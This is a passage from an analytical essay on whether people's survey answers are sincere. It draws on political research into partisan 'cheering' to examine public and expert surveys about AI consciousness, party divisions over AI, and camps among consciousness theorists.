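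Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why Trump supporters who voted by mail were more likely to deny it. If they had worse memories, Trump supporters who always voted in person should have made more mistakes too, and they didn't. Smith and colleagues' estimates also imply that supporting Trump roughly tripled the odds that a mail voter would deny voting by mail, when party, ideology and other characteristics were equal. Among people who had voted by mail in every statewide primary and general election in 2016 and 2018, and so were the least likely to have forgotten, it multiplied the odds by about seven, though that estimate is imprecise.

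The researchers have explained their finding in different ways. In Good Authority, they attributed it to motivated reasoning, a subconscious process. In the 2021 draft, they wrote of voters "misrecalling" how they had voted. Dolan (2024), in *Study reveals “lying for Trump” trend among mail-in voters in Florida*, reports that by the time the article reached a journal, they had concluded that these voters "were lying for Trump". Dolan adds that misreporting was about 12 percentage points more common among Trump supporters who followed political news closely than among those who didn't. That fits the later interpretation, because close followers of the news would have known what Trump was saying, and there is no obvious reason for them to have worse memories. But only about 7.5% of the people invited took part, and all of them lived in one state, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

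In both cases, respondents could see the answer or knew it from their own past. This makes the evidence strong, but it also limits how widely it applies, because people know much less about most survey questions and so have less to hide. The limit is especially relevant to AI consciousness, since respondents can't see whether an AI is conscious the way they could see the answer in the two photographs.

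### Evidence that misreporting is not common

Malka and Adelman argue that researchers have found little insincerity on the questions that divide the parties most. The early payment experiments mostly used dry economic questions with gaps of 9 to 15 points, and payment often removed at least half the gap. On Peterson and Iyengar's more contentious questions, most gaps were between 30 and 50 points, and payment removed only about a third. But a third of 40 is about 13 points, which is more than the whole gap in some of the early experiments. The comparison is rough because the studies measured gaps in different ways, but it suggests that heated topics have more cheering in absolute terms, along with much more real disagreement.

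Berinsky tested whether people who endorse political rumors believe them, using rumors about Obama's religion and about federal government involvement in the September 11 attacks. He tried several non-financial ways of encouraging sincere answers. According to Malka and Adelman, none changed the share of people who endorsed the rumors that suited their party. Either most of these people meant what they said, or the encouragement was too weak to stop them from cheering for their party. The second explanation remains possible because requests for honesty have had small effects in other studies.

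Payment didn't reduce partisan differences on COVID-19 either. In July 2020, Peterson and Iyengar asked five questions about the virus for a later study, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*. The parties differed by as much as 50 percentage points on one question and not at all on another, and neither 25 cents nor a dollar per correct answer reduced the differences. That April, Hunt Allcott and colleagues had paid some people to predict the number of confirmed cases, and Democrats predicted more than Republicans did with or without payment. Location data from mobile phones also showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties, as we would expect if people there really were less worried.

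Graham's own experiment examined another shift that many observers would suspect was cheering. After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats became much gloomier about the economy and Republicans much more optimistic. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 American adults to predict the next official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered a random group $2 for a correct prediction. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer and 0.38 with it, a drop small enough to be chance. When Graham counted only whether people expected each figure to get better, get worse or stay the same, the offer made no difference.

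Graham also found that paying respondents made them try harder. They took longer and were more likely to leave the survey window, presumably to look for information, but they remained as divided as before. He had asked people to write down their thoughts before answering, and paid respondents' reasoning was much the same as everyone else's. He concludes that the gap was mostly genuine, but allows that he could have missed a small effect.

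The experiment is good evidence that payment doesn't always make partisans' answers more alike, but weaker evidence that nobody was cheering. Most people have little idea how much the economy will grow, and in Bullock and colleagues' model such people can cheer without lowering the payment they expect to receive, however much is offered.

Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, tested for insincere answers without paying respondents. They invented political falsehoods, some that hurt the respondent's own side and some that hurt the other, and asked people whether they had heard and believed them. Nobody could have believed these stories beforehand, but someone who wanted to support their own side would claim to have heard the ones that hurt the other. Over eight rounds of interviews during and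 after the 2020 election season, people responded similarly to both kinds of story, although partisan bias grew modestly close to the election. Garrett and colleagues conclude that expressive responding is relatively rare. Their method may miss some of it, because an unfamiliar story is less useful for showing loyalty than a claim that one's party repeats every day.

The evidence shows that some people misreport their beliefs, and on a few questions researchers can show it almost beyond doubt. But when payment shrinks the gap, the change doesn't show how many people misreport, and some may still be insincere even when payment leaves the gap unchanged.

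### Do people act on what they privately know?

Prior and colleagues, who found smaller gaps when they paid respondents, called their results "good news for democracy" because voters who hide an inconvenient fact from a survey can still use it when they vote. Malka and Adelman disagree, because they expect even people who do hide such facts to vote out of loyalty.

They support this with an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews, who paid all of their respondents for correct answers to political questions. Some people earned the money if their own answer was right, and others only if a majority of their group voted for the right answer. The gap between the parties was about 5 percentage points when people answered for themselves and about 13 when they voted. A single voter rarely decides the outcome, so she can cheer almost for free. Malka and Adelman point out that a real election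 is more like the vote, and so should bring out more cheering than a paid survey does. (People may also think less carefully when their answer is unlikely to matter, so the larger gap need not be all misreporting.)

They also argue that partisans can give up a factual claim and keep the loyalty it supported. In a study by Martin Bisgaard, people often accepted economic news that was bad for their side but then changed their minds about who was responsible. If the economy did badly under their own party, they decided that the government had less influence over it. Khanna and Sood found that people who correctly read unwelcome evidence then questioned its credibility. Other researchers found that voters kept supporting a candidate after accepting that he had said false things. If people mostly use facts to justify choices they have already made, getting them to admit an unwelcome fact will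 rarely change their votes.

This is a plausible account of voting, but it doesn't apply to everything people do. In the Florida study, some habitual mail voters who supported Trump said in July that they would vote in person in November, then voted by mail again. Their answers reflected their loyalty, which may well have decided whom they voted for but didn't change how they cast their ballots.

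Graham replies that a survey of beliefs should measure what people believe, so someone who doesn't believe a claim shouldn't count as a believer just because she acts like one. Suppose that 40 out of 100 voters say an election was stolen, 10 of those 40 don't believe it, and all 40 vote the same way. Their answers predict their votes perfectly but overstate the number of believers by a third. The error would matter to anyone planning to publish evidence that the count was fair. That evidence might persuade some of the 30 believers that the election wasn't stolen, but the other 10 already don't believe it was.

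Graham seems clearly right on this point, since Malka and Adelman's evidence is mainly about how people behave. They might reply that researchers should care more about the loyalty than the belief. That is reasonable for someone studying elections, but it doesn't help someone who has asked for a probability and wants to know whether the respondent believes it.

Graham does not conclude that paid answers are always the better measure. If a respondent reached her ordinary answer through congenial inference, she may reason in the same one-sided way when she votes or argues with a friend, so that answer may be the better guide to her everyday judgments. The paid answer comes closer to what she would conclude from everything she remembers. A person asked about AI consciousness could likewise have two honest answers, depending on how she thinks about the question.

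## Do the public's answers about AI consciousness follow group identities?

Before political scientists paid survey respondents for correct answers, they already knew that Democrats and Republicans disagreed about unemployment and the war in Iraq, but they disputed how much of that disagreement was sincere. It is less clear that a comparable gap exists for AI consciousness. Surveys have found large differences between regions of the world on related questions, but when a 2026 poll asked American voters about legal rights for AI, Democrats and Republicans gave the same answers.

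### What people answer

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put the same questions to the American public and to AI researchers in May 2024. They recruited 838 adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and analyzed the 825 who reached and passed an attention check. The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation (582 people) took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not consciousness, so researchers with strong views about consciousness had no special reason to volunteer.

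The survey used the term "subjective experience", which it defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. About half of each sample estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed already, would exist by 2034, and would exist by 2100. The other half named the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both halves also estimated the probability that AI systems would never have subjective experience.

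| Question | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year it reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year it reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year it reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Probability of "never" | 10% | 25% |

For 2024, the public's mean answer was 16% and the researchers' was 12%, so the public was slightly more willing to see consciousness in existing systems. A minority of the public gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean well above the median of 5%. The researchers weren't simply more dismissive than the public, though, because they were less inclined to rule out AI consciousness forever. They gave "never" an average of 29%, compared with 37% among the public.

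Other surveys seem to give quite different results. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) cites one study in which most people attributed at least some consciousness to the language model GPT-3 and to a robot vacuum cleaner, and another in which most Americans saw some possibility that language models are conscious. The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked about sentience, which philosophers commonly define as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. About 20% of a representative sample of American adults thought that sentient AI already existed.

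A single set of opinions could produce all of these results. Suppose ten people put the probability that some current AI system is conscious at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 60 and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, almost exactly as in Dreksler and colleagues' public sample. Eight of the ten think AI might be conscious, two think it more likely than not that it is, and the typical person finds it very unlikely, so a newspaper could truthfully report any of the three. The real surveys used different words at different times, so the opinions they measured may also differ, but the headline figures alone don't show that they do.

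### When a question produces a number but not a belief

The 90% question in Dreksler and colleagues' survey asked for the year by which there would be a 90% chance that AI systems have subjective experience. The public's median probability of "never" was 25%, so at least half of the sample thought the chance of this ever happening was at most 75%, and no year would fit their view. But the survey didn't let them choose "never" here, and 360 people named a year, only two fewer than answered the 10% and 50% questions. Their median answer was 2075. Unless the people who saw this version were unusually open to AI consciousness, many of them gave a year that contradicted their own probability of "never".

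The two versions also gave different results for the same date. The median researcher who was asked about 2100 put the probability at 70%, while the median researcher who was asked when it would reach 90% named 2100. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing "never" option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable. The versions agreed much better in the middle of the scale. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the versions in the year the curves passed 50%. The missing option distorted answers mostly at high probabilities, because researchers who doubted the probability would ever get that high had no way to say so.

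When a poll asks the public about "consciousness" without defining it, many people probably answer about something other than subjective experience. Before defining subjective experience in detail, Dreksler and colleagues asked which of eight capacities something must have in order to have consciousness, sentience or agency. Each respondent saw only one of those three words. Someone who uses "consciousness" as philosophers do should pick subjective experience more readily for consciousness than for agency. The choices of the AI researchers surveyed did depend on the word, but members of the public picked subjective experience about equally often for all three. The public did distinguish between the words in other ways, such as in how often they required emotions or self-awareness.

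YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 American adults how likely it was that some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness", without defining consciousness. The answers spread across six options, none of which drew more than 28%. This spread could arise if many people held firm but conflicting opinions, or if few people had opinions and respondents understood the question differently.

Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers may be unstable when people have thought little about the subject, and that wording that emphasizes pleasure and pain may make people more skeptical. They also asked people how confident they were in their forecasts, from 0 to 100%. The average was 53% for the public and 52% for the researchers surveyed. If confidence reflected how much people had thought about AI, we would expect the researchers to be more confident. Most people in both groups may have chosen a moderate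 figure because they had little basis for an answer.

Surveys differ in how they treat people without a view, which can create or hide a gap between identity groups. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults whether generative AI systems, which produce text or images, can tell right from wrong (*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Twenty percent agreed, 56% disagreed and 24% neither agreed nor disagreed. The seven answer categories in their results don't include "don't know", so people with no idea probably ended up in the middle, with people who had thought about it and were undecided.

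Suppose a quarter of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans have no view on whether AI is conscious, and opinion among the rest is split the same way in both parties. If a survey requires a yes or no, and 70% of the unsure Democrats but only 30% of the unsure Republicans say yes, the parties will differ by 10 percentage points, even though those with a view don't differ by party. A "don't know" option would remove much of this gap. On political questions, Shen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they offered that option and told people it was fine not to know. But if the unsure members of both parties say yes equally often, forcing them to answer creates no gap.

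### Differences by party, age and experience with AI

Dreksler and colleagues tested whether age, gender, AI use, political views and religiosity predicted people's answers. They planned these tests as exploratory and report them only in a supplement. Their sample was large enough to describe the public as a whole, but it could easily miss a moderate difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the sample, 368 members of the public gave a probability for 2024, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. If 130 of them were Democrats and 130 were Republicans, the true difference would have to be about 8 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

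Testing whether such a gap is sincere would take far more people. Graham found that researchers' attempts to get more candid answers shrank partisan gaps by about a quarter on average, which would be 2 points of an 8-point gap. With answers as varied as these, a study would need roughly 18,000 partisans, half of them in a comparison group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. No survey of AI consciousness described here is nearly that large.

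The Lion's *Poll* (2026) gives party figures on a related question. On June 1–4, 2026, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 registered voters whether AI should always be treated as a tool under human control or whether advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Seventy-seven percent said AI should always be treated as a tool, 11% supported eligibility for rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure. Support was 11% among both the 1,013 Democrats and the 915 Republicans. Samples of this size could plausibly miss a real difference of about 3 points between the parties, but not one of 10.

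Other differences were larger. Twenty-one percent of voters aged 18 to 29 favored eventual rights, as did 24% of Black voters. If Americans' answers about AI follow an identity, party may not be the first one to examine. But the age difference could have more than one cause. Younger people might want to sound open-minded, or they might have formed different opinions by using chatbots more.

The poll also doesn't measure how likely voters think it is that AI is conscious. Someone might think a system probably has experiences but oppose giving it legal rights for fear of losing control of it. Someone else might support legal personhood for practical reasons, as with corporations, while being sure that the system feels nothing. Equal support for rights is therefore only weak evidence that voters in different parties consider AI consciousness similarly likely.

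Groups may also disagree sincerely because they connect consciousness with different abilities. Among people with an opinion, 73% of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample thought an AI system would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist, compared with 46% of the researchers. For convincing online conversation, the figures were 33% and 21%. As AI systems master such tasks, people who think the tasks require consciousness have a reason to consider AI consciousness more likely, while others need not change their views. The public and the researchers could then move apart without anyone expressing loyalty to a group.

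### Is skepticism a shared norm?

The largest differences appear in international data. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys and discussions with thousands of participants from more than 70 countries. In this series, 36.3% of people said they had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This is a weak measure of belief, because the word "or" lets people say yes if they only felt understood. The question is also about a feeling, and a chatbot can seem conscious to someone who puts the probability at 1%, just as a film can frighten someone who knows that nobody is in danger.

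CIP argues that resistance to the idea of AI consciousness is often a shared cultural norm, while belief tends to be a personal conclusion drawn from experience. If so, skeptics would be more likely than believers to give the answer their community expects.

One piece of evidence that answers follow group identities is that believers and skeptics give different kinds of reasons. Believers mention things an AI did, such as changing its tone over time or asking questions out of apparent curiosity. Skeptics tend to reject the idea outright, in remarks such as "It is just a bot." But this difference would probably appear even if both sides had thought equally hard. A believer can describe the conversation that convinced her, while a skeptic who has never had such a conversation can only explain why she thinks machines aren't conscious. The skeptic may also have reached her view on her own, and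 the believer may have learned how to interpret her chatbot's behavior from an online community for people with AI companions.

CIP's figures also suggest that many people who haven't attributed consciousness to AI don't reject the idea on principle. CIP reports that 58.3% of people find adaptive behavior convincing as a sign of consciousness. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% of them find it convincing but haven't felt that an AI understood them or seemed conscious.

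The stronger evidence is a regional difference. CIP asked people whether they agreed with a skeptic who will "always perceive AI as a well-oiled machine" and doesn't believe it is conscious. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93–100% agreed, compared with 19–22% in Southern Europe. CIP puts the widest gap between cultures at 78 percentage points.

Near-unanimous agreement in a region could come from a norm or from a sincere belief that nearly everyone there shares. For example, many people may believe for religious reasons that only God gives a creature a soul, and infer that no machine can have experiences. They can believe this sincerely even if they learned it from their community. Researchers can't tell from the regional percentages whether a norm is at work. They would need evidence that people expect disapproval if they disagree, or that people answer differently when their answers are anonymous.

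The statement is also a poor test of belief in AI consciousness. It combines a promise about how the speaker will always see AI, a metaphor and a denial, and someone could reject it because of any one of these. A Spaniard who thinks current AI isn't conscious but might change her mind would reasonably disagree with "always". CIP may be right that Southern Europeans are far more open to the possibility of AI consciousness, but the figures don't show that four-fifths of them think AI is conscious.

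Translation could also widen the difference. In English, "well-oiled machine" is usually praise for something that runs smoothly, but another language may have no equivalent with the same tone. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and this may be more common in some places. CIP could check for it by asking the same people about the opposite statement. If 95% of people in a region agree that AI is only a machine and 60% also agree that AI may be conscious, the 95% is weak evidence of what they believe.

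Small samples could also explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. CIP doesn't give the number of people in each region. If there were 15 from each, and all 15 agreed in one region but only 3 in the other, the true shares could plausibly be as close as 78% and 48%, a difference of 30 percentage points instead of 80. The widest gap among many regions and statements is also likely to be partly due to luck.

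The regional difference in how people respond to this statement is probably real, and culture plausibly contributes to it. But the claim that skeptics follow a norm while believers think for themselves goes well beyond the evidence.

### Are American parties taking sides on AI?

People who are unsure can follow their party only if they know its position, and until recently American parties gave few clear signals about AI. In a June 2025 survey by Pew, an American polling organization, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Eom and colleagues' survey that October similarly found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

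The balance between the parties in Pew's survey could be temporary, because their opinions were moving in opposite directions and the survey may have caught them as they crossed. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share had fallen by 9 points since 2023.

Polls about companies and government regulation show clearer party divisions. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against certain military and surveillance uses, has a gap of only 1 point. The parties evidently haven't adopted a single attitude toward all AI companies. Pew figures reported by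 The Washington Times (2026) show that 54% of Republicans have at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats. People may be judging the administration more than AI in their answers.

How far Democrats and Republicans differ on AI itself depends on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 29 to June 1, 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The gap was wider in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a few months later, in which 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

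Opinion may have become more divided by autumn, but the question format may also have widened the gap. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Eom and colleagues had asked about risks and benefits separately, and half of their respondents chose the middle answer, "somewhat", for benefits. Ambivalent respondents could give that answer in October 2025, but the ABC poll asked them to choose between good and bad, and party loyalty may have influenced some of their choices.

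The parties even seem to have switched sides on the gravest dangers of AI. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes a poll of 1,004 registered voters from late February and early March 2026, in which 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. In the autumn ABC poll, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The two polls asked different questions, and the gap in the Fox poll is small enough to be partly chance. But President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his attacks on voting by mail had apparently led some supporters to deny having voted that way. Some Republicans may have become less worried about AI because he dismissed the danger, while others may only have become less willing to admit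 they are worried.

Many voters still don't see AI as an issue that separates the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same as Trump, far more agreement across parties than on other issues. Annenberg suggests that AI may be too new a political issue for party lines to have formed. Together, the polls suggest that party lines are now forming around AI companies and the government's role, and perhaps around whether AI is good for society.

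None of these polls measures how likely people think it is that AI is conscious, and it's hard to predict which party would give higher estimates if the partisan division spread to that question. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI might dismiss talk of conscious machines as marketing, or suspect the company of exploiting beings that can suffer. A Republican who admires the industry might be impressed enough to think its systems have minds, or reject the idea because it invites regulation. People often need a politician or commentator to tell them which conclusion belongs to their side. AI researchers are more likely to know already what their colleagues think of someone who takes machine consciousness seriously.

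## Do experts' stated probabilities signal membership of a camp?

Suppose a neuroscientist named Ruth says there is a 3% chance that any AI system will be conscious by 2040. Colleagues could read several loyalties into that number. It is what they might expect from someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue, and perhaps from someone whose department doesn't take talk of conscious machines seriously. If she advises an AI company, a low number helps the company avoid awkward questions about how it treats its systems. It also sets her apart from the AI welfare movement, whose members think people may soon owe some AI systems moral consideration.

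Unlike the other loyalties, a theory of consciousness can give an expert a reason for her answer as well as a camp to belong to. Being a Democrat is not evidence about unemployment, but if Ruth has good grounds for thinking that only living tissue can be conscious, she has good grounds for giving a low probability of AI consciousness. Two experts might agree that a certain machine has a 40% chance of being conscious if functionalism is true (roughly, if consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of) and no chance otherwise. If one gives functionalism a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, they will put the machine's chance of being conscious at 36% and 4% respectively. Their answers differ by a factor of nine even though they agree about everything the machine does.

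*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by assessing AI systems under a range of theories. It concludes that the evidence against language models being conscious is not decisive, and that on some perspectives there is evidence in favor. Some theorists' own accounts also commit them to an answer. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Michael Graziano's attention schema theory entails that AI systems could be as conscious as we are, or as subject to the illusion of being conscious. Someone who accepts Graziano's theory and gives a high probability for future systems may just be applying it.

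### What 67 experts answered

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They asked about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with the capacity for subjective experience, which could be AI systems or simulated brains. They told participants to consider only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed.

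*Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025) looked for participants in digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organizations and the researchers' professional contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The questionnaire promised anonymity and asked people to suggest other suitable experts instead of forwarding the survey. Most participants worked in universities or other research organizations, and only two worked in industry.

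The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will ever create one. The median probability that someone would create one by the end of the century was 65%. For earlier dates it was lower: 50% for 2050, 40% for 2040, 20% for 2030 and only 4.5% for 2025. Participants also guessed the median answer for 2040 within their own field.

| Group | Participants | Median answer for 2040 | Average guess at the group's median |
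|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 35% | 33.2% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30.4% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

Experts in different fields gave quite different answers, although seven forecasters are too few to say much about forecasters in general. The experts' guesses about their peers' answers are better evidence of whether they were signaling. If the AI experts had been giving the number they thought their field expected, their answers should have been close to their guesses, but they guessed that their peers would say about 32%, and their median answer was 50%. The philosophers and scientists guessed almost exactly right, which could mean that they were conforming or that they knew their colleagues well.

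Conformity to one's field looks like a poor explanation for the AI experts' high numbers. Caviola and Saad suggest several others. The AI experts may have thought they had insights their peers lacked, or that their peers were too cautious. They may have underestimated how many people with high estimates had joined the survey. Or professional pressure may discourage people from voicing high estimates, which makes them seem rarer than they are. This last explanation would involve some misreporting, but more in conversations and at conferences than in the anonymous survey. An expert could also give a high number to show that she is ahead of her field, and her guess about her peers' estimates can't rule that out.

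The stated probabilities would be fairly ambiguous signals of camp membership anyway. The barrier participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that prevents anyone from creating digital minds. Someone who is 90% sure that civilization will create them by 2100 if it survives, but sees a 30% chance that it collapses first, should answer 63%. A researcher who is very worried about human extinction can therefore give the same number as someone who is mildly skeptical about machine consciousness.

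### How selection can look like signaling

People who expect conscious machines are more likely to study them, and this alone can create a gap between the probabilities given by specialists and by everyone else. Suppose that 20 of 100 philosophers put the probability of AI consciousness by 2040 at 60%, and the other 80 put it at 10%. The average is 20%. If 12 of the first group and 4 of the second take up the subject, these 16 specialists average 47.5%, even though everyone has answered honestly and nobody has changed their mind. A higher average among specialists therefore isn't enough to show that they give high numbers to fit in with their field.

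Something like this probably affected Caviola and Saad's survey, as they acknowledge. They asked participants how connected they were to communities active on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the Alignment Forum, where many people take the possibility of digital minds seriously. At least half of the 52 who answered chose 7, the top of the scale.

That connection has several possible explanations. People who already thought digital minds likely may have sought out these communities. Members may have raised their estimates because they kept hearing the same arguments from one another, which would be sincere bias. Or they may have raised them because they had learned more and the arguments were good. In all three cases, people could believe the numbers they state. Asking newcomers for their estimates when they join, and again a few years later, would help separate selection from influence, but it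 wouldn't show whether the influence came from good arguments or from repetition.

In *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an episode of the podcast Exploring Machine Consciousness, Caviola offers some evidence against a large selection effect. He points out that Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers found through their publications and got similar answers. The researchers' median for 2100, for example, was 70%, compared with 65% among his and Saad's participants.

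This is some reassurance, but the two surveys measured different things. Caviola says he is "pretty sure" that his participants would have given higher estimates if the survey had counted systems with less than a human capacity for welfare. Dreksler and colleagues did count them. So selection may have raised Caviola and Saad's numbers while the stricter definition lowered them, and the agreement between the two surveys may be partly a coincidence.

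Samples drawn from conference lists depend less on interest in AI. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) received answers from 247 people who had registered for one of two consciousness conferences in 2025. Asked to tick the groups in which some members are conscious, 6% ticked current AI systems and 39% ticked future ones. The question had no "agnostic" option, so an empty box could mean "no" or "I don't know".

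Of those who had written about consciousness, 44% ticked future AI, compared with a calculated 27% of the rest. As with digital minds, people who expect more of machines may be drawn to the subject, or studying it may change their views. The researchers did not identify this difference as reliable in their tests, so it may also be due to chance.

Disciplines differed more in their theories than in their answers about AI. Thirty-one percent of philosophers but only 10% of neuroscientists considered functionalist theories promising, yet 43% of philosophers and 38% of neuroscientists ticked future AI. None of the differences between fields was statistically significant after Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers corrected for the number of comparisons. If experts' answers about AI mainly showed which discipline they belonged to, those answers would probably have differed more between fields.

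### Do theoretical camps decide the conclusions?

There is better evidence that camps matter in research on the human brain. *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (Yaron, Melloni and Pitts, 2022) reviewed 412 experiments whose results had been interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. A machine learning program could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone, with about 80% accuracy. Most of the studies mentioned only one theory, and most interpreted their results after the fact instead of testing a prediction.

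Researchers in a camp might choose methods that they expect to favor their theory, or see support for it in whatever they find. Mudrik (2025) warns that the differences in method may have produced a "confirmatory bias" in the literature. But the pattern could arise with little bias if the theories are about different things. *Illuminating consciousness* explains that global neuronal workspace theory mainly concerns how information becomes available across the brain for a person to report, while higher-order theories concern what makes someone aware of being in a conscious state. Researchers interested in reports will naturally run experiments that use them, and the results will bear on global neuronal workspace theory.

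The review is therefore good evidence that researchers' camps influence their conclusions, probably in part through sincere bias. The researchers may have believed every interpretation they published, so the review isn't evidence of insincerity.

A more openly tribal episode came in September 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. This theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which any system has, brain or not, if its parts affect one another in the right way. The signatories objected to press coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory. Ruan and Li (2024) respond to such charges in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, arguing that much of the criticism stems from a gap between two levels of the theory and that its problems fall far short of making it pseudoscience.

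Signing a public letter is a way to take sides, but people also sign letters because they agree with them. Someone who privately thought the theory was merely mistaken might have signed out of loyalty or fear of ridicule, and the list of names wouldn't show it. So the letter shows that there are camps, but by itself it isn't evidence of insincerity or bias. To show insincerity, one would need to know what the signatories said in private.

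It is also unclear which answer about AI would signal a signatory's camp. Supporters of integrated information theory usually think conventional computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run. Their opponents include functionalists, who may give AI consciousness a high probability, and people who think consciousness requires biology, who will give it a low one.

Confidential answers suggest that the letter did not represent the views of the whole field. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers' survey, 26% of respondents considered the theory promising, including 29% of neuroscientists. At the larger of the two conferences, the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, support for the theory was 26%, down from 43% in a 2018–19 survey of the association's members. But support for higher-order theories had fallen further, from 51% to 23%, although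 nobody had organized a letter against them. The researchers think that a change in the survey's format may explain the general decline.

The third case is an experiment designed to stop camps from explaining away bad results. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of the two theories and researchers committed to neither. Before collecting any data, the group agreed on the design, predictions that would distinguish the theories, and how to interpret each outcome. They then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

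The team did not find the sustained synchronized activity in the back of the brain that integrated information theory had predicted. The workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, and this was mostly missing too. Neither camp gave up its theory, and a supporter of either can still object, for example, that the electrodes covered too little of the relevant areas.

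Keeping a theory after a bad result can be reasonable, even though it may look like stubborn loyalty. Suppose a theorist is 90% confident in her theory, and an experiment produces a result that is three times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Her odds should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which leaves her 75% confident. She would still sincerely defend the theory in public.

We might suspect a theorist of bias if she didn't lower her confidence at all, or if she dismissed as irrelevant a test she had accepted in advance. Even then, she might believe her own excuses. To show that she was insincere, we would need something like a private message admitting that the result had convinced her. The theorists' public reactions are compatible with both reasonable caution and sincere bias, and do little to show which was more common.

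### Public statements and confidential answers

If experts adjust their stated probabilities for an audience, what they say publicly should differ from what they say privately. The two are hard to compare, partly because public statements about AI consciousness often don't include a probability.

Dreksler and colleagues mention some of the best-known statements from people in industry. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Anthropic, by contrast, has begun assessing the welfare of its models. Suleyman and Anthropic disagree about what companies should do, but we can't infer from this how likely they think it is that a current model is conscious, just as we can't with voters' views on AI rights. Someone who puts the probability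 at 1% may still support welfare research as an inexpensive precaution. People also differ in how sure they want to be before they act. The median AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey wanted to be 65% confident that a system has subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration.

Academics do publish numbers, but these aren't always credences either. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that there is at least a 0.1% chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030. They added that the real chance is much higher and that they chose the low figure to be generous to skeptics. One of Caviola and Saad's participants nevertheless used that 0.1% as the starting point for a sincere estimate.

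Other experts avoid giving a number. When the podcast's hosts asked Caviola for his own estimates, he said he usually evades the question because he is a social scientist, not an expert on consciousness, though he added that his estimates would be slightly lower than his survey's medians. His reluctance gives little reason for suspicion, but if the experts most willing to state a number in public also hold the strongest views, public debate will seem more polarized than expert opinion is.

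David Chalmers and Patrick Butlin have both published on AI consciousness and agreed to be named as participants in Caviola and Saad's survey, but readers can't tell which answers were theirs, so their answers can't be compared with what they have published. The survey is even less useful for company staff, because two people from industry are too few to compare with anything their employers say.

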